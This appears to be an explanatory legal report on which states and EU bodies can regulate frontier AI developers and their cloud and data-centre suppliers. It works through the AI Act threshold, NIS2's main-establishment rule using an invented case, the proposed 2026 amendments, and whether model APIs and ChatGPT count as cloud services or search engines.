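# Regulatory jurisdiction over frontier AI developers and their compute suppliers

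## What gives a regulator authority over an AI developer or its compute supplier?

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority to make rules for people and companies and to enforce those rules. A frontier developer trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, and its compute suppliers provide cloud computing or data-centre space and power. Several states can usually claim jurisdiction over each of these companies, because its managers, offices, machines and customers are seldom all in one country.

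EU law has to settle which foreign companies it covers and whether one of the 27 member states or an EU body supervises them. EU cybersecurity law assigns each cloud or data-centre provider to the member state where it has its "main establishment", the one place in the Union that the law treats as the company's base. Whether such a rule could also work for frontier AI depends a good deal on how the industry divides its work.

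### From the chip to the customer

Frontier models run on accelerators, chips that specialise in the bulk arithmetic AI needs, and a large data centre holds tens of thousands of them. One company buys the chips, and often another owns the building and supplies it with power and cooling. A cloud provider rents the machines out over the internet under an arrangement called infrastructure as a service, in which the customer decides what software to run and the provider keeps the hardware working. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, attribute the popularity of renting to the large up-front cost of building and to economies of scale. The frontier developer is the cloud provider's customer, and its own customers send requests to the finished model through a model API, an online interface to a model that runs on someone else's machines.

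One company can do several of these jobs. Google owns chips, rents them out and develops frontier models through Google DeepMind. By contrast, Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

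The chain is often longer than this. Epoch AI points out that property developers or outside investors may own part of a data centre that carries a technology company's name. Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it on to its own customers. The big cloud companies also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own APIs, so a customer may deal only with the cloud company. An American cloud company's machines may well be outside America.

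### Training, inference and FLOP

Training makes a model by running enormous quantities of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. The difference matters to a regulator because a training run takes place on particular machines and ends before the model goes on sale, while inference continues for as long as the product has users, in any data centre that holds a copy of the model.

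Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half its computing in 2025 for inference and half for research and development (R&D), which includes training. In 2024, most of the R&D computing went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. A regulator who looked only at final training runs would therefore see a fairly small share of the computing a frontier developer rents.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. (People confuse this with FLOPS, which usually means operations per second, a speed.) If 10,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second, together they perform 4 × 10^18 per second and reach 10^25 in about 29 days.

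Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". Models with such capabilities are classed as having "systemic risk", and their providers have extra duties. The threshold was still 10^25 in the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's online copy, AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The Commission can also place a model in this class by decision, and it can move the threshold as technology changes. The Austrian regulator RTR puts the training compute of Meta's Llama 3 405B at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to the German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

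The count is cumulative. According to a recital of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, it includes initial training on bulk data, the generation of artificial training data and later fine-tuning. The total therefore applies to the model, wherever the computing takes place. If 5,000 of the chips in the example above were in one country and 5,000 in another, the model would cross the threshold on the same day as it would with all the chips at one site, even though neither site had done more than half the work.

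### Making rules and enforcing them

Lawyers distinguish the power to make rules for a company ("prescriptive" jurisdiction) from the power to enforce them against it ("enforcement" jurisdiction). *Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2019) lists a third power, that of courts to decide cases. *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024), a report by European and Chinese experts, treats the courts' role as part of the other two.

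The distinction goes back to the *Lotus* case of 1927, a dispute between France and Turkey before the Permanent Court of International Justice. The court held that states were broadly free to apply their laws to events abroad, but could not exercise their power on another state's territory without a rule that permitted it. The restriction on enforcement still stands, but the freedom to make rules has shrunk. Van Benthem and colleagues find that states now give a legal basis when they regulate foreigners' conduct abroad, that other states object when a claim goes too far, and that the accepted bases typically rest on some real link between the state and what it regulates.

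The EU can impose duties on a developer in California, but its inspectors cannot enter that developer's offices without American consent. To enforce those duties, it needs something inside the Union to act against, such as a subsidiary, a bank account or a business partner. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue in *Global AI Governance* that enforcement is the weak point of rules that apply abroad, especially for small states, which can seldom reach a large technology company's assets or the people responsible. They suggest enforcing the rules against local businesses that use foreign models. A jurisdiction with a large market can also make compliance a condition of entry. Ryngaert notes that such conditions are territorial in form even when their real target is conduct elsewhere.

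Jurisdiction is harder to determine for cloud companies because a state can order a provider on its own soil to act on data or machines abroad. Van Benthem and colleagues think an order to one named company probably counts as enforcement, but they leave open how far the customary rules allow its effects to extend abroad.

The two powers can also begin at different times within a single legal system. The AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models began to apply in 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It received its powers to investigate those providers, order changes and impose fines on 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

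### Four connecting factors

A connecting factor is a fact that ties a company or an activity to a particular regulator. Regulators in this field rely mostly on four of them.

*Establishment* means a company's seat or a lasting office in a country. On this basis, Ireland supervises a company that has its European headquarters in Dublin. An office gives the regulator an address, staff to question and usually some money from which to collect fines. The drawback is that the company chooses where to put the office.

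*Market* means the place where customers receive the product. The AI Act covers a Californian developer because it offers its model in the EU. The Act applies from "placing on the market", which is when a provider first makes the model available in the EU in the course of business, including through an API. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act does not cover research and prototyping before then. Competition authorities have long relied on a related idea, that a state may regulate foreign conduct with substantial effects at home. How large the effects must be is unsettled, and van Benthem and colleagues worry that almost everything online can be argued to affect almost everything else.

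*Location of equipment* gives a regulator authority through territory, the oldest kind of link. Finland can inspect a data centre because the building is in Finland. Territory works better for regulating power lines and fire doors than computing, because a cloud provider can split one job among servers in several countries, making it hard to establish where the processing happens, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can move the job to another.

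A state can claim authority based on *ownership or control* when one of its companies owns or controls the operation. For example, the United States gives orders to an American cloud company about machines that its subsidiary runs in Germany. A state's authority over its own nationals, including companies, is uncontroversial, but extending it to foreign subsidiaries because a national controls them is contested.

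That last dispute could affect much of the computing capacity outside the United States. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the country, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of total investment, which the researchers used as a stand-in for computing capacity. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the American share of investment was 56%. These figures are rough, because the researchers could identify no operator for projects worth 36% of the total, and the operator's nationality is only one form of control. Still, a government that pays for a data centre on its own soil may find that the United States has a legal claim to authority over the company that runs it. Richardson and colleagues caution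 that control depends on enforcement power, international agreements and the company's cooperation as well as a legal claim, and this applies to every connecting factor.

Customary international law has no rule for ranking overlapping claims to jurisdiction, according to van Benthem and colleagues, who doubt that states could agree on a ranking that was not arbitrary. States can instead hold back out of regard for each other's interests or negotiate a treaty.

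### Why the EU needs a rule for choosing

EU member states have such a treaty framework, which lets them adopt a binding rule on which state supervises which company. Without such a rule, a cloud provider with customers across the Union would have a market link to all 27 states. It might have to report a single break-in to 27 or more authorities, and two of them might order incompatible repairs to the same servers. A rule that picks a single home state avoids this, but the other 26 states then have to rely on one authority's diligence.

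The choice of supervising state matters more under an EU directive than under an EU regulation. Under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a *regulation* applies directly and in the same terms in every member state. A *directive* binds each state to a result but leaves it to choose the form and methods, so each state writes its own version. NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law and the source of the main-establishment rule, is a directive (Directive (EU) 2022/2555). Choosing the supervising state under NIS2 therefore also determines which national statute the company must obey, and these statutes may differ in detail.

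The AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, are both regulations, but uniform text does not by itself settle who enforces it. National authorities enforce the GDPR, so it has its own main-establishment rule, while under the AI Act the Commission supervises general-purpose models.

### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer rents accelerators from an American cloud company and trains a model on them in two data centres. It sells access to the model by API, both directly and through the cloud company's marketplace.

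| Place | Company | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Developer | Managers run the company |
| Dublin | Developer | A small subsidiary handles sales and legal work |
| Seattle | Cloud company | Managers take the security decisions |
| Luxembourg | Cloud company | A group company signs the contracts for the EU |
| Warsaw | Cloud company | The EU security team works |
| Stockholm | Landlord | Managers run the company that owns the Finnish data centre |
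| Finland | Landlord's building | The first data centre hosts part of the training run |
| Texas | Second data centre | The rest of the training run takes place |

Each connecting factor links the companies to a different set of countries. Establishment links the developer to Ireland and the cloud company to Luxembourg or Poland, depending on whether contracts or security staff count for more. Every member state where customers use the model has a market link, whichever of the two sales channels they use. The equipment is in Finland and the United States. Control links the developer and the cloud company to the United States, and the landlord to Sweden.

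Enforcement power is spread just as widely. Finnish inspectors could enter the Finnish data centre, but the building belongs to a Swedish-run company, the machines belong to an American company, and a third company designed the job they are running. An Irish authority could serve papers on the Dublin subsidiary, but the people who could alter the training run are in California.

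## How does EU law pick the country that supervises a cloud or data-centre provider?

The American cloud company and the Swedish-run landlord in the invented case have links to four EU countries, not counting their customers. For cybersecurity, NIS2 is meant to give each company a single supervising state, using the procedure in Article 26 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022).

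NIS2 applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors ranging from electricity and hospitals to cloud computing and data centres. They must protect their computer systems with measures such as access controls, backups, encryption and checks on suppliers. They must also send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification.

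The directive defines a cloud computing service as one that gives customers remote, on-demand access to a pool of shareable computing resources. The American company provides such a service when it rents out accelerators. A data centre service houses and runs IT equipment, together with its power supply and cooling.

### The general rule and the listed services

Most organisations fall under the jurisdiction of the member state where they are established. One established in several states falls under the jurisdiction of all of them at once, according to recital 113 in the explanatory preamble to *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*. A chemicals manufacturer with plants in Germany and Spain therefore deals with both countries' authorities, which should cooperate and avoid punishing it twice for the same conduct.

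Article 26 makes exceptions. Telecoms companies fall under every state where they provide their services, and public bodies under the state that set them up. Eleven types of digital business fall under the state of their main establishment:

- three kinds of company in the internet's domain-name system
- cloud computing providers
- data-centre providers
- content delivery networks, which keep copies of online material close to its users
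- managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT
- managed security service providers, which help other organisations to manage cybersecurity risks
- online marketplaces
- search engines
- social networks

According to Recital 114, these services get special treatment because they cross borders so readily that only one member state should have jurisdiction over each provider. A company that runs both a public telecoms network and a cloud service can still come under two jurisdiction rules. It is less clear whether a model API counts as one of the listed services.

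### Three tests in a fixed order

A listed provider finds its main establishment by working through three tests and stopping at the first one that yields a member state.

1. Decisions: the state where the provider predominantly takes its decisions on cybersecurity risk-management measures.
2. Operations: if nobody can determine that state, or if the provider takes those decisions outside the EU, the state where cybersecurity operations take place.
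3. Headcount: if the operations test gives no clear state either, the state that contains the provider's largest EU establishment by number of employees.

The decisions test concerns the security measures that NIS2 requires, which the provider's management body has to approve. Under Recital 114, the place where these decisions are taken will usually be the provider's central administration in the EU. DIGITALEUROPE (2022), a trade association for technology companies, warned during negotiations on the directive that a test based on risk-management decisions would leave companies unsure who supervised them, and that the word "predominantly" made this worse. It contrasted the draft with data protection law, which uses the place of central administration unless another office takes the relevant decisions.

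Article 26 and recital 114 also differ slightly. The article refers to the member state where the provider predominantly takes the decisions, while the recital adds the words "in the Union". Suppose managers in Seattle take nine out of ten security decisions and managers in Luxembourg take the tenth. If decisions worldwide count, no member state has the predominant share, and the operations test applies next. If only decisions taken in the EU count, Luxembourg has all of them. The recital's wording favours Luxembourg, but the article can be read either way.

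The directive does not define "cybersecurity operations", but its natural meaning is the daily work of watching networks for intrusions and responding to them. Large providers often split this work between sites to provide 24-hour coverage. If the work were split evenly between two member states, the headcount test would apply.

Under the headcount test, a provider's main establishment is in the member state where it has the single establishment with the most employees, including those who don't work on security. A provider with three German offices of 100 people each and one Spanish office of 150 would have its main establishment in Spain. DLA Piper's *NIS2 directive explained* (2025), a law firm's guide, paraphrases the test as the member state with the largest workforce, which would point to Germany, but the text of Article 26 supports choosing Spain.

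None of the tests refers to where the provider's machines are. Under Recital 114, an establishment means real activity through stable arrangements, and having computer systems in a country does not in itself amount to a main establishment there. A provider with all its European servers in Finland could therefore be supervised by Portugal.

Providers first apply the tests to themselves. Article 27 requires them to give their national authority the addresses of their main establishment and other legal establishments in the EU, and to report changes within three months. The national contact point passes this information to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which keeps a registry. DLA Piper expects authorities to scrutinise companies' claims, and advises companies to keep evidence of where they make decisions. The firm considers it unclear whether the main establishment must move when a reorganisation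 moves the decision-makers. Article 26 contains no procedure for settling disputes in which two authorities both claim jurisdiction over a provider or both deny having it.

### The cloud company, with Warsaw as a branch and as a sister company

Under NIS2, the provider is most naturally the Luxembourg company, because it signs the contracts with EU customers. Managers in Seattle take its security decisions, so the place where those decisions are taken doesn't identify a member state. The test is then where the company's cybersecurity operations are carried out.

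Suppose the EU security team in Warsaw is a branch of the Luxembourg company. A branch is not a separate legal person, so the Luxembourg company itself employs the security staff and has establishments in two member states. Because its security operations take place in Warsaw, Poland supervises the whole company under Polish law, including the contracts office in Luxembourg.

Now suppose that the Warsaw team works for a separate Polish company with the same American parent, and nothing else changes. The Luxembourg company then has only one establishment, in Luxembourg. If the rule applies to each company separately, Luxembourg supervises that company, and there is no need to identify a main establishment. According to training slides from the Italian employers' federation Confindustria Lombardia, the Italian version of the rule puts a listed provider under Italian jurisdiction if Italy is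 the only member state where it has an establishment. The main establishment has to be identified only when a provider has establishments in several member states.

The operations test is supposed to identify one of the provider's own establishments, and a supplier's office is hardly an establishment of its customer. The Luxembourg company's security operations still happen in Warsaw, and the test doesn't specify who must perform them, so one could argue that it points to Poland. But on that reading, any provider that hired a monitoring contractor in Romania could come under Romanian supervision.

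The Polish company might also need its own supervisor. A business that manages cybersecurity risk for others can be a managed security service provider, which is on the list, and the directive's definition makes no exception for work done for companies in the same group. If the company is large enough for NIS2 to apply, Poland would supervise the security team and Luxembourg would supervise the cloud service it protects.

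### One company or the whole group?

The answer for the sister company depends on treating each legal person separately, as Italy does. Rinaldi (2026), a technology lawyer in Milan, reports in the note *NIS2* that the Italian cybersecurity agency ACN applies the main-establishment rule to the establishments of a single legal entity, not those of a group. Some Italian companies had not registered in 2025 because a sister company in another EU country made most of the group's security decisions. ACN considered this wrong, and the companies had to register by 28 February 2026.

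Recital 114 suggests the opposite. Its last sentence says that when a group of companies carries out the services, the main establishment of the controlling company counts as that of the group. In the invented case, the controlling company is American, makes its decisions in Seattle and runs its EU security operations in Warsaw. The whole group would therefore fall under Polish jurisdiction, whatever the legal form of the Warsaw team.

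| Reading of the rule | Warsaw team is a branch | Warsaw team is a sister company |
|---|---|---|
| Each company separately | Poland | Luxembourg, with Poland possibly supervising the security company |
| The group as a whole | Poland | Poland |

ACN's reading has the firmer basis in the text. Article 26 applies the tests to an "entity", which the legislation defines as a natural or legal person that can hold rights and obligations in its own name. A corporate group does not meet that definition. A recital can help a court interpret an article, but it cannot replace the article's wording. The stated aim of having only one state in charge supports the group reading. So does the recital's statement that it is not decisive whether a company operates through a branch or a subsidiary, the distinction on which the Italian result depends.

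Rinaldi accepts that ACN's interpretation fits the directive but objects to the result. He argues that groups usually manage security centrally and sell the same service everywhere, yet each national company must answer to its own authority for decisions it often did not make, under technical requirements that vary by country. DLA Piper writes as though a group could follow the law of the state where it has its main establishment, which suggests that practitioners have not agreed on one reading. Only the Court of Justice of the EU could settle the question for all member states.

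On the Italian reading, the hypothetical group can move supervision of its cloud service from Poland to Luxembourg by incorporating its Warsaw branch, without any staff changing office.

### The Stockholm landlord

The landlord supplies the Finnish building with power and cooling. If it also runs the facility, it provides a data centre service. (If it only let an empty hall to a tenant who installed everything, it might not meet the definition.) Its managers in Stockholm run the company and presumably take its security decisions, so Sweden supervises it under the decisions test, and no further test is needed. The data centre's location in Finland doesn't change this, even if it is the landlord's only one.

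Legal form matters here too, because many property groups put each building into its own company. If a Finnish subsidiary owned and operated the data centre and had no establishment elsewhere, Finland would supervise it on ACN's reading, even if the managers in Stockholm still made every decision. On the group reading, Sweden would remain the supervising country.

The two compute suppliers behind the training run in Finland therefore have different supervisors. Sweden supervises the building and its power supply, while Poland or Luxembourg supervises the cloud service running on the machines inside. Finland supervises neither under this rule.

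### Providers with no establishment in the EU

A listed provider that has no establishment in the EU but offers services there must appoint a representative, a person or firm that authorities can contact in its place. The representative must be in a member state where the provider offers its services, and the provider then falls under that state's jurisdiction. If the American cloud company closed its Luxembourg and Warsaw operations and sold to Europe directly from Seattle, it could appoint a law firm in Lisbon, as long as it offered services in Portugal. Portugal would then supervise it for the whole EU.

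Under recital 116, a provider counts as offering services only if it plans to serve people in at least one member state. A website that Europeans can open is not enough. Taking orders in a member state's language or currency, or mentioning customers in the EU, can be evidence of such a plan. The provider must give the representative a written mandate that covers its duties under the directive, including incident reporting.

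If a provider ignores this obligation, every member state in which it provides services may take legal action against it. It could therefore face as many as 27 supervisors instead of one of its choosing. Even if it appoints a representative, authorities can still bring proceedings against the provider itself. However, the directive offers no special means of collecting a fine from a company without assets in the EU.

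### What the supervising authority can demand, inspect and fine

NIS2 divides organisations into "essential" and "important" ones. A cloud or data-centre provider that exceeds the EU's size limits for a medium-sized enterprise is essential, so a large cloud company comes under the stricter regime. Its authority can:

- inspect its premises, with random checks
- order regular or one-off security audits, for which the provider normally pays if an independent body carries them out
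- scan its systems for weaknesses
- demand documents, data and proof that it follows its own security policies

For important organisations the authority must wait for some sign of a breach. According to ACN's *NIS* (2026), a set of answers on supervision, the Italian agency can inspect an essential organisation at any time, but an important one only after receiving evidence or information that suggests a violation. It also collects information from both kinds outside inspections, through registration data, periodic reports and self-assessments.

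When an authority finds a problem, it can issue a warning, give binding instructions with deadlines, order the provider to stop the conduct, or make it publish details of the breach. It can place a monitoring officer in an essential organisation for a set period. If an essential organisation still does not comply, the authority can seek to temporarily suspend a certificate or licence for the service, and can ask a court or other competent body to temporarily bar the chief executive from managing the organisation. Suspension has little effect on a provider that needs no certificate or licence to operate.

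Authorities can impose fines in addition to these orders. For breaches of the security or reporting duties, each state's law must set a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover for essential organisations, and at least €7 million or 1.4% for important ones, whichever is higher in each case. The percentage applies to the turnover of the whole undertaking to which the organisation belongs. If the invented cloud group had a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine for its Luxembourg company would be at least €1 billion. The group is therefore relevant to calculating the fine even if, as in Italy, it is not considered in choosing the authority.

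All of these powers affect the parent company in Seattle only indirectly. The Polish or Luxembourg authority can order the provider to improve its access controls, but if engineers in Seattle design those controls, the provider has to persuade its parent to change them. The threat of a large fine is probably the authority's best way to get the parent to act.

### Acting across borders

Authorities outside the provider's home state have a supporting role. If Finnish cybersecurity inspectors had doubts about the data centre, they could not open their own NIS2 case against the Swedish landlord, but they could ask the Swedish authority to act. They could also act themselves if Sweden asked for their help. Article 26 allows a state that receives such a request to take measures, within the limits of the request, against a listed provider that has systems or services on its territory. Finland's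 other laws, such as those on building safety, still apply to the site.

Article 37 makes cooperation a duty. An authority that receives a reasoned request must help in proportion to its resources, and the help can include on-site inspections and audits. It can refuse only if:

- it lacks the legal competence
- the request is out of proportion to its supervisory tasks
- helping would harm the state's essential interests in national security, public security or defence

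Before refusing a request, the authority must consult the other authorities concerned and, if one of the states involved asks, the Commission and ENISA. Authorities can also agree to supervise jointly. But Article 37 sets no deadline for a reply and gives no EU body the power to overrule a refusal. Finland would therefore have little recourse if the Swedish authority were short of staff.

### Twenty-seven national versions

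The European Parliament and Council gave member states until 17 October 2024 to write the directive into national law and apply it from the next day. Bulgaria was 16 months late. Its new duties for companies began to apply on 17 February 2026, with reduced penalties until 1 June, according to the Стандарт newspaper report *ЕС хвърля 52 милиона евро срещу тези престъпници* (2026). Such a delay does more harm under a home-state rule than under an ordinary one, because a listed provider with its main establishment in Sofia could serve customers in 26 other countries whose authorities had no jurisdiction over it.

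The national laws also differ in content. NIS2 sets a minimum, and a state may demand more. Rinaldi describes significant differences in how states identify the organisations that NIS2 covers and in how they apply the rules to them. DLA Piper notes that local customers and professional bodies may also press a group's subsidiary to follow the rules of the country where it operates, even if another state's law governs it.

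The directive limits these differences for cloud and data-centre providers by requiring the Commission to adopt common technical requirements for their security measures. At present, a state can add to those requirements.

### The amendments proposed in January 2026

On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed changes to NIS2 in its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The changes are not yet law. Several of them concern jurisdiction.

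The duty to appoint a representative would extend from the listed services to every essential or important organisation that offers services in the EU but has no establishment there. Telecoms companies would also need one, but would remain under each state where they provide services. A new rule would place airlines under the state that licensed them.

ENISA's registry, which now covers only the listed services, would cover all essential and important organisations. These organisations would have to report changes within two weeks, compared with the three months the listed services have now.

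ENISA would also help with cross-border supervision. It would analyse, in a report updated every year, which organisations could cause the most trouble in several countries at once. Where appropriate, it would recommend that national authorities form joint examination teams to support the supervision of particular companies. A large cloud company would be an obvious candidate for such a team. If the authorities asked, ENISA could also take part in joint supervision or help them assess a company's security measures. National authorities would still make the decisions, because ENISA could not impose a team. They would have to tell ENISA when they received help from one another, which would at least create a record of how often this happens.

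Another change would make the choice of home state matter less. Member states could no longer add their own technical requirements where the Commission had adopted common ones. The cloud company would then face the same technical requirements under Polish or Luxembourg supervision, although one authority might enforce them more vigorously than the other.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive as regards simplification measures* (2026) does not amend the paragraph that contains the three tests, although the Commission's web page on the package advertises simpler jurisdictional rules. It also does not address the disagreement over groups. Under the amended text, either Poland or Luxembourg would still supervise the hypothetical cloud company, depending on the legal form of its Warsaw team.

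The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have equal power to decide on the proposal, as the European Parliament's *Amending the NIS 2 Directive as regards simplification measures* (2026) explains. Karniyevich reported in *New EU Cybersecurity Package* (2026) that the Commission was aiming for political agreement by early 2027. Member states would have a year after the directive enters into force to change their laws, so companies would probably see little change before 2028.

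The timetable may also depend on the Cybersecurity Act 2, a companion proposal that the NIS2 amendments cite repeatedly. That proposal has met more resistance than the amendments. It would let the Commission exclude high-risk foreign suppliers from critical sectors, and several governments have questioned whether the EU has the power to do this, according to a summer 2026 legal commentary on Mondaq. According to the commentary, a political agreement was possible before the end of the year, under the Irish presidency of the Council.

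### One address for incident reports

A break-in at a cloud provider can trigger reporting duties under several EU laws at once, such as NIS2 and, if the intruders reached personal data, the GDPR. In November 2025 the Commission separately proposed a single entry point for these incident reports, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. ENISA would operate the entry point, as Mondaq's *European Commission Announces New Cybersecurity Package* notes.

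The Council agreed its position on simplifying the rules for data protection, privacy and cyber reporting on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The reporting rules will not change until the Council and the Parliament agree on a common text. Until then, a listed provider reports under the law of its home state, whose authorities inform ENISA and the other affected states where appropriate. The entry point would simplify reporting, but Article 26 would still determine which state supervises the provider.

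## Do frontier developers and their model APIs fall under that rule?

NIS2 covers specific types of service, and AI development is not one of them. A frontier developer therefore falls under the main-establishment rule only if something it sells fits one of the eleven listed types. The most likely candidates are cloud computing and online search.

According to *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) NIS2 in Belgium*, guidance from the Belgian cybersecurity authority (CCB), a side activity can bring an organisation under NIS2, and the law then applies to all its networks and information systems. On that reading, a developer whose API counted as a cloud service would also have to protect the systems where it stores unreleased models.

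### Testing an API against the cloud definition

Under *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text* (European Parliament and Council), a digital service counts as cloud computing if it gives customers "on-demand administration and broad remote access" to pooled computing resources, and if the pool is scalable, elastic and shareable. Recital 33 explains most of these terms.

A customer of a model API opens an account, and its software sends text to the developer's servers, where a scheduling program passes each request to a machine that holds a copy of the model. The model produces an answer, and the customer usually pays by the amount of text processed. This is plainly a digital service, which EU law defines as a service normally provided for payment, at a distance, electronically and at the customer's individual request.

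The API also offers broad remote access, because customers can reach it over the internet from ordinary laptops and phones.

A pool is scalable if the provider can allocate its resources flexibly regardless of their location, and elastic if the provider adds and releases them as demand changes. When requests to a large API increase, the developer loads copies of the model onto more machines, possibly in another country. Customers don't see this happen, but the definition doesn't require them to.

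Resources are shareable when many users share access to the same equipment and the provider processes each user's work separately. Accelerators often process requests from several customers in one batch while keeping the answers separate, so an API seems to meet this condition too. The recital's list of computing resources includes servers, storage, applications and software, and a running model is software.

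On-demand administration is the element that is difficult to apply to model APIs. The recital describes it as the customer's ability to provision computing capabilities, such as server time or network storage, without involving anyone at the provider. An API customer can increase its usage tenfold without speaking to the developer's staff, and every request consumes server time. But the customer doesn't choose, configure or manage a server. Some APIs also let customers reserve capacity, store files or keep a customised version of the model, and these functions look much more like administration.

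### Software as a service, or only answers?

The forms of cloud computing in the recital include software as a service, where customers use the provider's application over the internet, and platform as a service, where they get tools for building and running their own applications. CCB repeats examples from the European Commission's 2020 impact assessment for NIS2, including Dropbox and Salesforce as software services and Google App Engine as a platform.

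People who store files in Dropbox don't manage its servers either. If using Dropbox involves enough on-demand administration to meet the definition, sending requests to a model probably does too. An API also resembles a platform, since customers build their own products on it.

Frontier developers rent most of their machines, but they may still meet the definition of a cloud provider, because CCB says that hosting is not one of the criteria. The impact assessment, however, describes a platform provider as hosting hardware and software on its own infrastructure, so "software as a service" is the safer label for a developer that rents.

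The argument against inclusion is that API customers receive model outputs and don't administer any computing resources. A translation agency that runs its software on rented servers sells translations, and few people would call it a cloud company, even if its customers upload documents through a website instead of emailing them.

The directive's structure supports this objection. Search engines and social networks also run software on large, elastic pools of servers that users reach remotely. If that were enough to make them cloud services, their separate entries in the directive would add very little. The overlap would also have odd effects on supervision, because a large cloud provider is classed as "essential" while a search engine is normally only "important".

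This is a good reason not to treat every online application as a cloud service. It is a weaker reason to exclude an API that businesses set up for themselves and build into their own software, because such an API resembles the platforms on the Commission's list. Treating the API as a cloud service therefore seems the better reading, but a developer could reasonably contest it, particularly if its API offers no storage, reserved capacity or customised models.

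### No authority has settled the point

No court judgment, regulator's decision or official guidance appears to address whether a model API is a cloud service under NIS2. CCB calls the definition broad but doesn't discuss AI models in its answer on cloud providers. Guidance from the Finnish authority NCSC-FI, *Digital infrastructure, digital services and ICT services*, reproduces recital 33 without applying it to AI models.

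National laws are unlikely to help, because legislators tend to copy the directive. The Danish Agency for Digital Government shows that Denmark's NIS2 law repeats the directive's cloud definition almost exactly. BvD's *When is a cloud also legally a cloud?*, a German legal commentary, found the same in the German government's draft law.

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed amendments that would clarify the scope of NIS2 for healthcare, electricity, hydrogen and chemicals. They contain no adjustments for cloud computing or data-centre services, according to heise online's *Cybersecurity*. Recital 34 of the existing directive says that new kinds of cloud service are expected to appear, which favours a flexible reading, although its only example is computing close to where customers generate their data.

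Commentary is scarce too. The most direct discussion is *OpenAI's cybersecurity is probably regulated by NIS*, an online post by someone who says they are not a lawyer. It covers the earlier EU and UK rules, so it is weak authority on the later directive. The post suggests that Anthropic's API might be a cloud service, and notes that the British regulator has accepted some software and platform services as cloud services. But it finds this case less clear-cut than the case for treating ChatGPT as a search engine.

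### When a model becomes a search engine

NIS2 takes its definition of an online search engine from a 2019 regulation that protects businesses that depend on online platforms. The definition covers a digital service that lets users search, in principle, all websites with a query on any subject, and that returns related information in any format. Under the directive that NIS2 replaced, a service had to return links to count as a search engine. The newer wording fits a chatbot better, since a chatbot usually generates its own answer from several pages.

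A model that answers only from what it learned in training falls outside the definition, even if people use it instead of Google, because it doesn't search any websites. A model that can search the web is probably covered. Developers often sell both through the same API, with web search as an optional tool, so the classification may depend on which functions a customer has switched on.

### The designation of ChatGPT

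The European Commission has classified a chatbot in this way under a different law, the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA regulates online intermediaries and places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to elections, minors and fundamental rights.

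OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 159.1 million monthly recipients in the EU over the six months to 31 March 2026, more than three times the threshold. According to Search Engine Journal, the Commission described ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to users' prompts and queries, including by searching the web.

Lawyers had disagreed about whether a service that composes answers could be a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued six months earlier that it could, because legal classification should depend on the service's function. The Commission took much the same approach. An analysis on Mondaq concludes that what a service does matters more than what its provider calls it, and that providers of other assistants with web search should expect similar treatment.

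It is less certain how much of ChatGPT the designation affects. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the 159.1 million search users are only some of ChatGPT's users, and that the model can answer without searching the web. They think OpenAI may have to include the chat function in its risk assessment as a "related system", but leave open whether the Commission will ever designate that function separately.

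How a model is offered to users also matters. In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, a Commission source said the conclusion would have been different for a model built into a social network, as Grok is.

The Commission and a national regulator supervise ChatGPT under the DSA. The Commission alone enforces the extra duties for the largest services, and it shares enforcement of the other duties with the regulator of the member state where the provider has its main establishment. The Irish lobbying register lists OpenAI's EU company, OpenAI Ireland Ltd, at a Dublin address (Lobbying.ie, *OpenAI Ireland Ltd*, 2024), so that regulator is Ireland's Digital Services Coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán. The AI Act gives the Commission's AI Office separate powers over AI built into designated search engines.

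### Does the designation carry over to NIS2?

It has no automatic effect there. A designation triggers duties under the DSA, and NIS2 doesn't oblige a national cybersecurity authority to follow it.

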